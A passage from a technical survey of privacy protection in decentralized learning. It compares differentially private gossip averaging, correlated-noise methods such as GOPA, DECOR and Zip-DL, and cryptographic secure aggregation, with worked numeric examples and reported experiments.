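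Koskela and Kulkarni then tested random graphs of 50 nodes, varying the chance of a link between any two nodes from 10% to 40% and drawing 200 connected graphs for each value. On sufficiently well-connected graphs, none of the sampled pairs violated the condition. On large rings, the condition fails for any two nodes separated by less than about 16.6% of the ring's length, so on a ring of 100 nodes it fails for the 16 nearest nodes on either side. A slowly alternating change at a nearby node reaches U at almost full strength, while much of the noise from the far side of the ring averages out on the way.

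When the condition fails, the squared sensitivity may grow faster than T/n, but still at most in proportion to T. For strongly convex losses, Koskela and Kulkarni prove that if the condition holds for every pair, the main error due to privacy noise scales as it does in central training. Otherwise, their error bound is multiplied by n times the largest share, up to the local-DP level.

### Finding the worst pattern

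The condition describes long runs, but setting the noise for a particular run requires the pattern of changes that an observer could detect most easily. Finding that pattern exactly is computationally hard in general. Bellet and colleagues' formula avoids the search by adding up absolute values, as if every pair of gradients could change in the most revealing way at once.

Suppose a record takes part in three rounds and the matrix in the formula has ½ on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. The absolute values of the entries add up to 2.7. To reach this total, each change would have to point in the opposite direction to the other two, which is impossible. If the model has only one parameter, the maximum is 1.9, with two changes in one direction and one in the other. If it has more parameters, the changes can point 120 degrees apart, and the maximum is 2.1.

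Koskela and Kulkarni calculate a tighter upper bound by semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method that takes such geometric limits into account. They also find a lower bound by searching for revealing patterns. In realistic test cases the two bounds agreed to within a few percent, so little further improvement is possible this way. For the same training runs on a 10 × 10 grid, the new upper bound gave a smaller ε than Bellet and colleagues' formula. On fast-mixing networks, the different bounds were practically the same.

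### A test with 50 nodes

Koskela and Kulkarni trained a logistic regression model on MNIST handwritten digits, with the data split evenly over 50 nodes. They compared gossip averaging with central DP training and with DECOR, an algorithm by Allouah and colleagues in which neighbours share noise. They used two random graphs. One had a 15% chance of a link between any two nodes and a spectral gap of about 0.17, and the other had a 60% chance and a gap of about 0.64. They set δ to 10⁻⁵ and averaged the results over five runs.

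At ε = 0.3, gossip averaging on the sparser graph was less accurate than central training. At ε = 2, it was almost indistinguishable from central training even on that graph. This fits the theory, in which strong noise magnifies the error from slow mixing. The difference between gossip averaging and DECOR also shrank as ε grew, although DECOR's guarantee covers an observer who reads every message.

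In each run, Koskela and Kulkarni chose one node at random to protect and calibrated the noise to give the stated ε against an outsider who reads the messages of the most revealing other node. A node in a worse position could have less protection. The stated ε also doesn't cover what nodes can learn from messages the protected node sends them, so the match with a trusted aggregator doesn't extend to a curious neighbour. In the two-node example, the outsider who reads U's messages has a μ of 0.45 for V's data after two rounds, but U itself has a μ of 1.41.

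The theory also applies only to a fixed network with a symmetric gossip matrix, so it does not cover the changing graphs that spread privacy losses more evenly. The experiment uses only a simple model and evenly distributed data.

### Gradients that depend on unseen models

A gap in the proofs affects both the T/n result and the pairwise losses that Bellet and colleagues calculate. The equation O = AG + BZ treats the gradients in G as given, but a node computes each gradient at a model that depends on earlier gradients and noise. This causes no difficulty in central training, because the observer has seen the earlier outputs, and Pillutla and colleagues show that the guarantee for Gaussian noise is then the same even when later gradients depend on those outputs.

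Bellet and colleagues state their theorem for gradients that may depend on anything in the past. Koskela and Kulkarni give a restricted version, in which gradients depend only on the data and on what the observer has seen. This version does not cover ordinary training when some messages are hidden from the observer.

In the two-node example, U computes u₂ at the average of the two round-1 models, so u₂ depends on V's round-1 message, which the outsider who reads only U's messages never saw. If V's record changes, both v₁ and u₂ change, but the calculation that gave a squared sensitivity of 0.2 counts only the change in v₁.

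The true value can be lower or higher. Suppose U's loss is half the squared distance between its model and its record, the learning rate is ½ and clipping has no effect. U's gradient step then halves the weight of V's earlier message, and the squared sensitivity falls to about 0.06. But if U's loss curves downwards, so that the gradient step doubles the model's distance from its starting point, the weight doubles and the squared sensitivity rises to 0.5. The losses of neural networks curve downwards in some directions, so a proof can't rely on the gradient step reducing the weight.

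Local DP doesn't have this gap. Someone who reads every message can calculate the model at which each node computes its next gradient, so the restricted theorem applies, and MAFALDA-SGD's guarantee therefore holds for ordinary training. With independent noise, a node also keeps its local guarantee against observers who see less, which limits the harm if a pairwise calculation overstates the node's privacy.

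## Noise that cancels between participants

MAFALDA-SGD lets each node cancel part of its own earlier noise, but nodes can also cancel each other's noise. If one node adds a random number to its message and a neighbour subtracts the same number from its own, the noise hides the data in both messages without changing the network's average.

### One adds, the other subtracts

Suppose A and C are each linked only to B. The three hold the records 12, 0 and 6 respectively, and want to compute the average. A and B privately agree on the number 20, which A adds to its record and B subtracts from its own. B and C agree on −7, which B adds and C subtracts.

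| Node | Record | Shared noise | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +20 | 32 |
| B | 0 | −20 − 7 | −27 |
| C | 6 | +7 | 13 |

The messages add up to 18, so the average is still 6. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the shared numbers learns little about a record from these messages if the nodes draw the numbers from a wide enough range.

However, cancelling noise alone doesn't provide differential privacy, because the average is exact. Anyone who knows the average and the records of B and C can calculate A's record as 3 × 6 − 0 − 6 = 12. If A had held 11, an average of 6 would have been impossible, so the DP inequality fails for every finite ε unless δ is 1. In training, the nodes would reveal an exact average of their gradients in every round.

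Shared noise also does not hide A's record from B, which knows the 20 and can subtract it. If a node has several neighbours, they can collude to subtract the noise they share with it.

### Methods that keep the average exact

Some methods reveal the average but are designed to hide everything else. Gupta, Katz and Chopra (2018), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy in Distributed Average Consensus*, do this with whole numbers. If the three records lie between 0 and 12, their sum is at most 36, so the nodes can calculate modulo 37, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 37. Each node sends every neighbour a random number from 0 to 36 over a private link. A node's mask is the sum of the numbers it received minus the sum of those it sent.

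Suppose the masks of A, B and C are 30, 20 and 24. A adds its mask to its record, 12 + 30 = 42, and sends the remainder after dividing by 37, which is 5. B sends 20 and C sends 30. The three messages add up to 55, which leaves a remainder of 18, so the average is again 6. Every mask from 0 to 36 is equally likely, so A's message is equally likely to be 5 whatever its record is. Gaussian noise, however strong, always makes some records slightly more likely than others.

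Gupta and colleagues prove that colluders with unlimited computing power learn only the sum of the honest nodes' records, as long as the honest nodes remain connected once the colluders are removed. To guarantee this against any t colluders, the network must stay connected after any t nodes are removed. If the colluders do split the honest nodes into separate groups, they learn each group's sum. On the path, B separates A from C, so B can learn each of their records.

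In *Privacy Preserving Average Consensus*, Mo and Murray have each node cancel its own noise over time. The noise a node adds to its messages shrinks each round and sums to zero, so the network still reaches the exact average. But someone who reads the messages of a node and all its neighbours can calculate what the node would have sent without noise in each later round, and so how much noise it added. If the later noises are −7 and −3, the first was +10, and subtracting that from the node's first message reveals its starting value. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Consensus* (2017) demonstrates this weakness with an observer whose estimate converges to a node's starting value as the network reaches agreement.

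The privacy of such methods was also hard to measure. He, Cai and colleagues (2019) note in *Privacy-Preserving Average Consensus* that theory had not quantified it, and propose measuring it by the highest probability with which other nodes can infer a node's starting value. The conference abstract of *Privacy Preserving Average Consensus*, however, gives a condition under which the method is (ε, δ)-differentially private. That condition presumably depends on a narrower definition of neighbouring datasets, because the usual definition rules out differential privacy for any exact average.

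Subspace perturbation applies a similar idea to the auxiliary numbers that ADMM and related methods keep for each link. One component of these numbers settles during training, while the other never does but has no effect on the solution, so the nodes can start it at large random values to hide their data. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization via Subspace Perturbation* (2020) tested starting values with a variance of one million on averaging, least squares and LASSO, a form of regression that favours simple models. In all three cases, the nodes reached the same solution as without the noise.

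*Privacy-Preserving Distributed Expectation Maximization for Gaussian Mixture Model using Subspace Perturbation* (2022) uses the technique to fit a mixture of bell curves to data spread over a network. The nodes compute several exact averages at each step, so the noise's large variance hides individual contributions but doesn't limit what the averages reveal about them.

### Adding a little noise that stays

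To obtain DP, each node can add a small amount of independent noise that nobody cancels. Sabater, Bellet and Ramon (2020), in *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging*, call their version GOPA, for "gossip noise for private averaging". Node u holds a value x between 0 and 1 and publishes

x_u + Σ_v Δ_uv + η_u.

Here Δ_uv is the Gaussian noise that u shares with its neighbour v, who uses −Δ_uv, and η_u is u's independent noise. The shared noise cancels in the average, leaving only the independent noise.

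The two kinds of noise have different jobs. Independent noise hides each node's effect on the average, and since all n nodes contribute to it, each needs to add only 1/n of the variance that local DP would require. Shared noise hides the differences between nodes. If the standard deviations are σ for the independent noise and τ for each shared number, the theorem for the worst connected network, a path, amounts to

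μ² ≤ 1/(nσ²) + n/(3τ²).

If every pair of nodes shares noise, the second term falls to 1/(nτ²). In both cases, n is the number of honest nodes that stay online, and these nodes must form a connected network.

With 10,000 users, ε = 0.1 and a δ of about 10⁻⁷, each user needs independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the error in the average is 0.0061. Under local DP, each would need about 61, and the resulting error of 0.61 would make the average useless for values between 0 and 1. The table gives the standard deviation that each shared number needs. In the middle row, each user picks 20 partners at random if everyone is honest and online, and 40 if only half are.

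| Who shares noise | All honest and online | Half honest and online |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Random partners | 34.7 | 28.4 |
| Neighbours on a path | 9,655 | 6,115 |

Choosing partners at random is the practical option. If each user picks 20 others, each has about 40 partners on average, because others also pick them. The number of partners needed grows only logarithmically with the number of users.

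Sabater and colleagues used GOPA to average gradients for a logistic regression model on house-price data, with 10,000 users who each held one or two records. With ε = 1 for the whole run and noise set on the assumption that only half the users were honest, GOPA came close to the accuracy of a trusted aggregator. Training under local DP diverged unless the learning rate was extremely small.

GOPA also lets users prove that they followed the protocol. They publish commitments, which fix their numbers without revealing them, and anyone can check that the shared noises cancel. They also use zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing anything else, that their values lie in the allowed range and that their independent noise has the right distribution. If the standard cryptographic assumption behind these checks fails, users could cheat, but the proofs would still reveal nothing extra about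 their data.

Researchers have since extended the result beyond Gaussian noise. *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (2026) shows that correlated local noise can match central DP even when δ is zero and for general measures of error. It leaves open how participants could generate such noise efficiently and securely.

### DECOR, step by step

GOPA computes a single average. Allouah and colleagues use the same two kinds of noise in DECOR to train a model over many rounds. Before training, each pair of neighbours exchanges a random seed in one round of encrypted messages. In every round, each node then

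1. computes a gradient on a randomly chosen record and clips it to length C;
2. uses its seeds to generate one noise vector per neighbour, which one of the pair adds and the other subtracts;
3. adds independent noise from a private source;
4. takes a step against the noisy gradient and sends the resulting model to its neighbours;
5. averages the models with the weights in W.

The neighbours don't need to communicate about noise again, because the same seed gives both of them the same numbers in every round.

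The guarantee is secret-based local DP, so the observer may read every message but doesn't know all the seeds. Suppose q participants collude, leaving m = n − q honest nodes. Allouah and colleagues state their theorem in Rényi form. In terms of μ, it gives for one round

μ² ≤ (2C)² · [1/(mσ²) + (1 − 1/m)/(σ² + aτ²)].

The first term covers what the honest nodes' average reveals, which only independent noise can hide. The second covers the differences between nodes, which both kinds of noise hide. The algebraic connectivity a measures how well connected the honest part of the network is. For n nodes, a is n if every pair is linked, 1 for a star, 2(1 − cos(2π/n)) for a ring, and 0 if the network is disconnected.

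Allouah and colleagues also provide a program that calculates the exact value for a given network. The table shows the result of the same calculation for node A and a single message, assuming that changing A's data changes A's gradient by 1, σ is 1 and τ² is 10. In the triangle, A and C also share a link.

| Observer | μ on the path | μ on the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper with no seeds | 0.62 | 0.60 |
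| B, with its own seeds | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| B and C together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The path protects A almost as well as the triangle does against an eavesdropper, but against B it protects A no better than local DP with the same independent noise, which would also give a μ of 1. On the triangle, B doesn't know the number that A and C share.

For losses that meet a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity, the error remaining after long training is proportional to d/(n²ε²), where d is the number of parameters. This rate matches that of central DP and holds on any connected network. It also holds against colluders if they make up at most a fixed fraction of the nodes and the other nodes stay connected without them.

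Allouah and colleagues tested DECOR with 16 nodes connected in a ring, in a torus or all to one another. On synthetic least-squares problems and on logistic regression, DECOR's loss was about a tenth of local DP's and close to central DP's. They also trained a small neural network on MNIST digits, protecting single records instead of whole nodes. At the strictest privacy budget, central DP was almost ten percentage points more accurate than local DP, and DECOR on a ring was within one point of central DP.

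In all these tests, the researchers calibrated the noise against an outside eavesdropper. Protecting against a curious neighbour would take more noise, because a neighbour knows some of the seeds. The comparison also gave DECOR a slight advantage, because the researchers tried three combinations of σ and τ for each budget and kept the best, whereas the other methods had only one possible noise level.

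*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* replaces the Rényi accounting with Gaussian DP and reports better accuracy at the same ε, again with 16 nodes on a ring and a torus. Some improvement is to be expected, because the conversion that Allouah and colleagues use in their proofs is loose. For μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of 5.3, while the exact value is 4.4. But the newer formula also uses the clipping bound C where theirs uses 2C, which halves μ for the same noise. 2C is correct if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing data, not by blanking it out. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from this difference and not from tighter accounting.

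### Noise left over on sparse networks

Shared noise disappears from the network's mean immediately, but not from each node's model. Suppose the nodes on the path average with these weights:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| B | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| C | 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |

A adds v₁₂, B adds −v₁₂ + v₂₃, and C adds −v₂₃. After one averaging step, the noise in their models is

- A: ⅔v₁₂ + ⅓(−v₁₂ + v₂₃) = (v₁₂ + v₂₃)/3
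- B: ⅓(v₁₂ − v₁₂ + v₂₃ − v₂₃) = 0
- C: ⅓(−v₁₂ + v₂₃) − ⅔v₂₃ = −(v₁₂ + v₂₃)/3

Node B receives every other node's model, so all the shared noise cancels in its own. A and C don't exchange models, so each keeps noise that the other's would have cancelled. Every further averaging step shrinks this remainder by a third, but in training, the next round adds new noise before the remainder is gone. If all nodes were linked to each other with equal weights, a single step would set every model to the mean and cancel all the shared noise.

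Sparse networks also need stronger shared noise for the same privacy, since a is smaller. In a ring of 100 nodes with equal weights, a sensitivity of 1, σ = 1 and τ = 30, each round has a μ of 0.13 against an eavesdropper. The table compares the resulting standard deviations with those under local DP at the same μ, ignoring the learning rate and the effect of the noise on later gradients.

| Where the noise is | DECOR | Local DP |
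|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at one node | 1 | 7.5 |
| One node's model after one round | 14 | 4.3 |
| One node's distance from the mean after many rounds | 23 | 26 |
| Added to the network's mean per round | 0.1 | 0.75 |

After one round, the individual models are more than three times as noisy under DECOR as under local DP. Over a long run, they end up about equally far from the mean under both methods. Shared noise pushes neighbours in opposite directions, so the next few averaging steps remove most of it. Independent noise can push a whole stretch of the ring the same way, which takes hundreds of averaging steps to even out. DECOR mainly helps the mean, adding 7.5 times less noise to it in every round.

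The convergence bound of Allouah and colleagues gives a much more pessimistic estimate of leftover noise. If its unspecified constants are set to 1, the term for shared noise on a ring takes about 1,900 rounds to fall below the main privacy error with 16 nodes, and about 100 million with 100 nodes. The theorem requires far more shared noise than the exact calculation does, and it doesn't account for how quickly noise between neighbours averages out. Still, tests with 16 nodes can't show how DECOR performs on a long ring.

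### Designing the noise for the whole network

On the path, if A and C both add z and B subtracts 2z, one averaging step removes the noise completely from all three models. DECOR can't produce this pattern because A and C aren't linked and so don't share a seed.

Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, let any two nodes have correlated noise, whether or not they are neighbours. They describe all the correlations in one covariance matrix R. Independent noise and DECOR are special cases. Their algorithm, CorN-DSGD, chooses R to minimize

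Tr(W R Wᵀ),

the total noise variance in the nodes' models after one averaging step, while keeping every diagonal entry of R⁻¹ below a limit set by the privacy budget. Smaller entries mean stronger protection. R must have an inverse, because otherwise some combination of messages would contain no noise. Standard software can find the best R, and Rodio and colleagues did so for networks of up to 100 nodes.

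Experiments on CorN-DSGD used 20 nodes on random graphs and three tasks: a quadratic problem, logistic regression and a small neural network for MNIST digits. At ε = 10, CorN-DSGD performed better than DECOR on all three. The advantage was greatest when any two nodes had at most a 40% chance of being linked, and almost vanished when every pair was linked. Both methods beat local DP at every privacy budget from ε = 3 to 40.

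These tests also assumed that the attacker was an outside eavesdropper, and the guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. In the basic algorithm, all nodes receive R and the same seed, which they use to generate the entire noise vector, including the part that DECOR keeps private. Any participant can therefore calculate everyone's noise and subtract it. Rodio and colleagues describe an extension in which different groups of nodes hold different seeds and each node also has private noise. An attacker can then remove only the shared noise of the groups it belongs to, but this leaves less freedom to design the correlations.

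The quantity they minimize also counts all remaining noise equally. Further averaging removes the noise that makes the nodes differ from each other, but not the noise in the network's mean. A design that looks best after one step may therefore not be best for a long training run.

### Different noise for each neighbour

*Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes Zip-DL, in which each node sends every neighbour a differently perturbed copy of its model. The method needs no shared seeds or agreements between nodes. When all weights are equal, each node draws one random vector for each neighbour and one for itself, then subtracts the average of these vectors from each of them.

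In the four-node ring, suppose A's model is 6 and it draws noise values of 9 for itself, −3 for B and 0 for D. It subtracts their average, 2, to get 7, −5 and −2. A then uses 13 as its own copy and sends 1 to B and 4 to D. The adjusted noise values add up to zero, so they don't change the network's mean.

Because A keeps a noisy copy too, B and D can't collude to recover the 6 exactly. They could if their noises were z and −z, but here averaging their copies gives only (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Averaging still halves the typical error of a single copy. If six neighbours average their copies, the error falls to a sixth, whereas with independent noise it would fall only to 1/√6, or about 41%.

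Biswas and colleagues compared Zip-DL with Muffliato and with training without noise. They used 128 nodes with six neighbours each, and divided CIFAR-10 among them so that most nodes had pictures from only two of the ten classes. Muffliato used ten averaging rounds per gradient step and Zip-DL used one. At each noise level, both methods added noise of the same variance to a message.

One attack was membership inference based on the loss. In another, called linkability, the attacker tried to identify which node's training set had produced a given model. In both, the attacker knew all the training data and how it was divided, but not which part belonged to which node.

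At a moderate noise level, Zip-DL reduced the success of the linkability attack by 52 percentage points and accuracy by only four, to 72%. Muffliato needed eight times less noise to reach comparable linkability, and then sent 10.5 times as much data before its accuracy reached 50%. With stronger noise, its accuracy never reached 50%. When the membership attack was equally successful, Zip-DL was up to 37% more accurate. Muffliato did better only when noise was very weak and the network was fixed, because its extra averaging rounds then helped more than the noise hurt.

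Both attacks examined one model at a time, and the membership attack was harder to stop than the linkability attack. A neighbour who averages A's messages over 100 rounds reduces the noise tenfold, and near convergence A's model itself changes little between rounds. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that Zip-DL works best against attacks that don't combine information from several rounds.

They also prove a pairwise network DP guarantee, but they report noise levels for their tests and no ε. The proof assumes that adding Gaussian noise to a model adds Gaussian noise of a fixed relative size to its gradient, which isn't true of neural networks in general. One factor in the bound more than doubles with every round, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

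A more basic problem is that the proof adds up the privacy losses from separate messages, as the Muffliato formula does. This is riskier when the noises are meant to cancel. In the example with A, B and D, suppose the random draws have a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity. Each copy alone then has a μ² of 1.5, so adding them gives a total of 3 if B and D collude. The true value is 6, because the average of the two copies contains so little noise. With six colluding neighbours, the sum would be too low by a factor of six. The accounting of Bellet and colleagues avoids this error.

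Biswas and colleagues point out that noise slows convergence less in Zip-DL than in DECOR. The main noise term in DECOR's convergence bound comes from its independent noise, which Zip-DL doesn't have. But the independent noise also protects the mean of the models. Zip-DL's noise leaves that mean unchanged, so it gives no DP guarantee against someone who obtains the mean.

### When participants drop out

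Cancellation fails if one of the two users who share a number doesn't send their message. In GOPA, the remaining partner can reveal the number so that everyone can subtract it. Sabater and colleagues therefore assume in their privacy analysis that the attacker knows every number a missing user shared. Each user needs enough partners to stay protected after some of those partners leave.

If nobody reveals the numbers, the result is still correct on average but noisier. In the example with 10,000 users, a single leftover number with a standard deviation of 34.7 adds an error of 0.0035, compared with the usual 0.0061. If a user drops out after sharing noise with 40 partners, the added error is about 0.022. On a path, even one leftover number would add an error of about 0.97, which would ruin the result.

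In DECOR, as Allouah and colleagues describe it, every node takes part in every round. In the example with a ring of 100 nodes, one missing message leaves two shared numbers uncancelled, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.42 to the mean, about four times the usual 0.1. The neighbours could reveal those two numbers afterwards, but they couldn't safely reveal the seeds, because that would also expose the noise of every other round. Zip-DL is less fragile because a node can draw noises that cancel among the neighbours it expects to reach, so noise remains only if a message is lost after the draw.

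Slow participants are a problem for privacy as well as accuracy. Suppose a GOPA user's message is delayed, and the user's partners assume that the user has left and reveal the numbers they share with the user. If the message then arrives, only the independent noise still hides the user's value. In the example with 10,000 users, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.61 on a value between 0 and 1, which gives a μ of 1.6. A user who expected an ε of 0.1 would then have an ε of about 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

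## Noise compared with cryptographic secure aggregation

GOPA and DECOR partly hide each message by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. Secure aggregation also adds random numbers that cancel, but of a different kind that hides each message completely. It reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't protect the sum.

### Masks that hide a message completely

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed the protocol that most later ones build on. They wanted phones to train a shared keyboard model through a server that could recover only the sum of their updates.

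Suppose three participants hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9. They calculate modulo 100, as in Gupta and colleagues' method for exact averages. Each pair agrees on a random whole number from 0 to 99, and one of them adds it to their own number while the other subtracts it from theirs. Participants 1 and 2 draw 31, participants 1 and 3 draw 58, and participants 2 and 3 draw 12.

| Participant | Input | Masks | Message |
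|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +31 + 58 | 93 |
| 2 | 7 | −31 + 12 | 88 |
| 3 | 9 | −58 − 12 | 39 |

The messages add up to 220, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 100, and this is the sum of the inputs. Participant 1's message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the input is, so the message 93 alone reveals nothing about the input 4. The three messages together reveal only the sum of the inputs.

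Gaussian noise that cancels out can't hide a value as well as a uniform mask, so the shared noise in GOPA and DECOR has to be large and still leaves a small privacy loss. Uniform masks leave none, but they work only on whole numbers in a known range, so participants must first round their parameters. If a message goes missing, the leftover uniform mask also makes the result useless, whereas leftover Gaussian noise would make it less accurate. For example, if participant 3 disappears, the other two masked messages add up to 81 instead of 11.

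### Agreeing on seeds and repairing dropouts

A model with a million parameters needs a million masks for every pair. To avoid sending them all, each pair agrees on a short seed, as in DECOR, and expands it into masks. The messages are then safe only from attackers with limited computing power.

The pair can agree on the seed in public with the Diffie–Hellman method. Suppose everyone calculates modulo 23 with base 5. Participant 1 picks the secret number 7 and publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. Participant 2 picks 3 and publishes the remainder of 5³, which is 10. Participant 1 then raises 10 to the power of 7, participant 2 raises 17 to the power of 3, and both get a remainder of 14. An eavesdropper sees only the 17 and the 10. With the much longer numbers used in real protocols, nobody knows a practical way to work out the secrets from the published values.

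To prepare for dropouts, each participant splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. If any two shares should be enough to recover the key, the participant picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, and each share is one point on that line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key. If more shares are required, the participant uses a curve instead of a line. If participant 3 drops out, the remaining participants send the server their shares of its key. The server uses them to regenerate the 58 and the 12, then subtracts both from 81 to get 11.

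A delayed message causes the same problem here as in GOPA. If participant 3's message arrives after the server has rebuilt that participant's masks, the server can calculate 39 + 58 + 12 = 109 and so learn the 9. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask, which each participant chooses alone and also splits into shares. Suppose participant 3's second mask is 25, so it sends 64. The server may request the second masks of participants who finished or the keys of those who dropped out, and honest participants never reveal both for the same participant. If participant 3's message arrives late, the server can calculate only 34, which is 9 + 25.

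The number of shares needed to rebuild a secret depends on how much participants trust the server. A threshold of just over half is enough if the server follows the protocol. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server might misreport who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read some participants' memory.

Secure aggregation makes each phone send 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection when 1,024 phones each contribute about a million 16-bit values. Most of the increase comes from the size of the sum, since adding 1,024 such values can take 26 bits, which adds 63% to the traffic. A sum over six neighbours would need only 19 bits, which adds 19%.

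Newer protocols are faster for large groups. In *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), a small committee of participants adds up shares of everyone's updates. For 100,000 participants with 100,000 parameters each, this is 4.6 times as fast as the previous best protocol. But these speedups apply when a server coordinates one large sum per round, whereas a peer-to-peer network computes many small sums.

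### Many small sums

In gossip training, every node adds up its own neighbours' models. In the first round on the four-node ring, B received a 6 from A and a 3 from C. If A and C agree on a mask, B instead receives two random-looking numbers that reveal only the models' sum, 9. B can still calculate its average, (0 + 9)/3 = 3, but it can no longer double A's message to recover A's record.

A mask cancels only at a node that receives both halves of it. In most networks, a node's neighbours have different neighbours, so the node must prepare a separately masked copy for each receiver. It agrees on the masks for each copy with the receiver's other neighbours, which are its own second-degree neighbours. Secure aggregation therefore requires nodes to communicate securely across two links, whereas ordinary gossip needs only one. If a receiver has just one neighbour, masking cannot hide that neighbour's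 model, because the sum is the model itself.

In *Decentralized Learning Made Easy with DecentralizePy*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2023) tested masking with 48 nodes over 10,000 rounds. Masking increased traffic by about 3%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, accuracy was comparable with and without masking, but on CIFAR-10 it was three percentage points lower with masking.

The researchers attribute this loss to their floating-point masks. A computer that keeps seven significant digits stores 0.1234567 plus a mask of 1,000 as 1,000.123. After the mask cancels, only 0.123 is left. Floating-point masks also don't wrap around the way numbers modulo 100 do, so they can't hide a value perfectly.

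### CESAR and sparse messages

CESAR avoids most of the rounding loss by converting parameters to whole numbers, keeping six decimal places. Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Zip-DL, describe it in *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024). They designed it to combine masking with sparse messages, in which a node saves traffic by sending only some of its parameters. Two nodes rarely choose exactly the same parameters, and if only one of them sends a masked parameter, nothing cancels the mask.

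Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 are the neighbours of a receiver R:

1. Node 1 picks parameters 1, 2 and 4 to send, node 2 picks 1 and 2, and node 3 picks 1 and 3.
2. The three nodes exchange these lists, along with random seeds.
3. Each pair masks the parameters that both of them picked. Each node's copy of parameter 1 gets two masks, and parameter 2 gets one at nodes 1 and 2.
4. Each node discards the parameters with too few masks. If the minimum is one, parameters 3 and 4 go.
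5. The nodes send the rest to R, where the masks cancel.

If each node picks parameters at random with probability α and R has d neighbours, a node ends up sending an expected fraction

α · (1 − (1 − α)^(d−1))

of its parameters. With six neighbours, a node has to pick 34.2% of them to send 30%.

Biswas and colleagues tested CESAR on five tasks with 32 or 48 nodes. The largest model was GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. That is more than ten times as many as ResNet-18, the largest model in the experiments with independent noise at every node. Masks cancel exactly, so unlike noise, they do no more harm to large models than to small ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 0.5 points lower and 0.3 points higher than in unmasked training that sent the same share of parameters.

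The extra traffic and running time depended on how nodes chose which parameters to send. The table shows the increases over unmasked sparse training on CIFAR-10 when nodes sent about 30% or 50% of their parameters.

| Parameters picked | Neighbours | Extra data | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 7–11% | 11–14% |
| At random | 6 | 7–11% | 13–22% |
| Largest first | 3 | 12–18% | 18–21% |
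| Largest first | 6 | 25–35% | 45–57% |

A node that picks parameters at random can describe its choice with a short seed, but one that picks the largest parameters has to send the full list to every second-degree neighbour. The overhead therefore grows with the number of second-degree neighbours and hardly depends on the size of the network. In a test with five neighbours per node, CESAR's overhead was 2.25 GB per node with 48 nodes and 2.49 GB with 288. CESAR sends two thirds less data than ordinary training with full models, but the saving comes from its sparse messages rather than the masks.

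Nodes send the lists unmasked, and CESAR's privacy proofs don't cover what the lists reveal. This could matter when nodes send the largest parameters first. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that in a keyboard model, the positions of a gradient's non-zero entries can show which words a person has recently typed.

CESAR handles dropouts without rebuilding any masks. If a neighbour crashes, the receiver ignores every parameter the neighbour had picked and uses its own value instead. Since no node reveals a mask, a late message can't expose its sender. In a test on CIFAR-10, nodes crashed at the worst moment, after agreeing on masks but before sending their models. Accuracy was 72.4% without crashes, 72.1% when each node had a 10% chance of crashing in each round, and 71.5% at 20%. The simulation notified neighbours of each crash directly, whereas real nodes would have to wait for a timeout.

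### Splitting the models themselves

In *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning*, Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen (2024) proposed three protocols under the name PPDL. In the simplest, participants split their models into shares and need no masks.

The inputs are again 4, 7 and 9, and any two shares are enough to recover a secret. The participants choose the lines 4 + 2x, 7 + 5x and 9 + x, and each participant receives one point from every line.

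| Share of | At participant 1 (x = 1) | At participant 2 (x = 2) | At participant 3 (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 28 | 36 | 44 |

The totals lie on the line 20 + 8x, so any two of them reveal the sum, 20. If participant 3 disappears after handing out its shares, the other two can still calculate a sum that includes its 9. (Real protocols do this modulo a large prime, so that a share reveals nothing about the secret.)

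Each participant sends every other participant a model-sized set of shares, then sends them all its totals. This takes about twice as much traffic as exchanging the models openly. Ghavamipour and colleagues reduce the traffic by packing several parameters into one share. They report that PPDL was much more efficient than conventional secret sharing in tests with up to 1,000 participants, a million parameters and 30% dropouts.

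PPDL assumes that all members of a subgroup are linked to one another and that most participants are honest. It therefore suits a small consortium better than a sparse network, where a node's neighbours usually aren't linked to each other.

### What colluders can learn from the sums

Secure aggregation stops attacks in which a curious node subtracts one neighbour's model from another's or cancels models out, because the node never sees individual models. It also prevents a node from using a detector like Palanciyan's, which checks neighbours' messages for sabotage.

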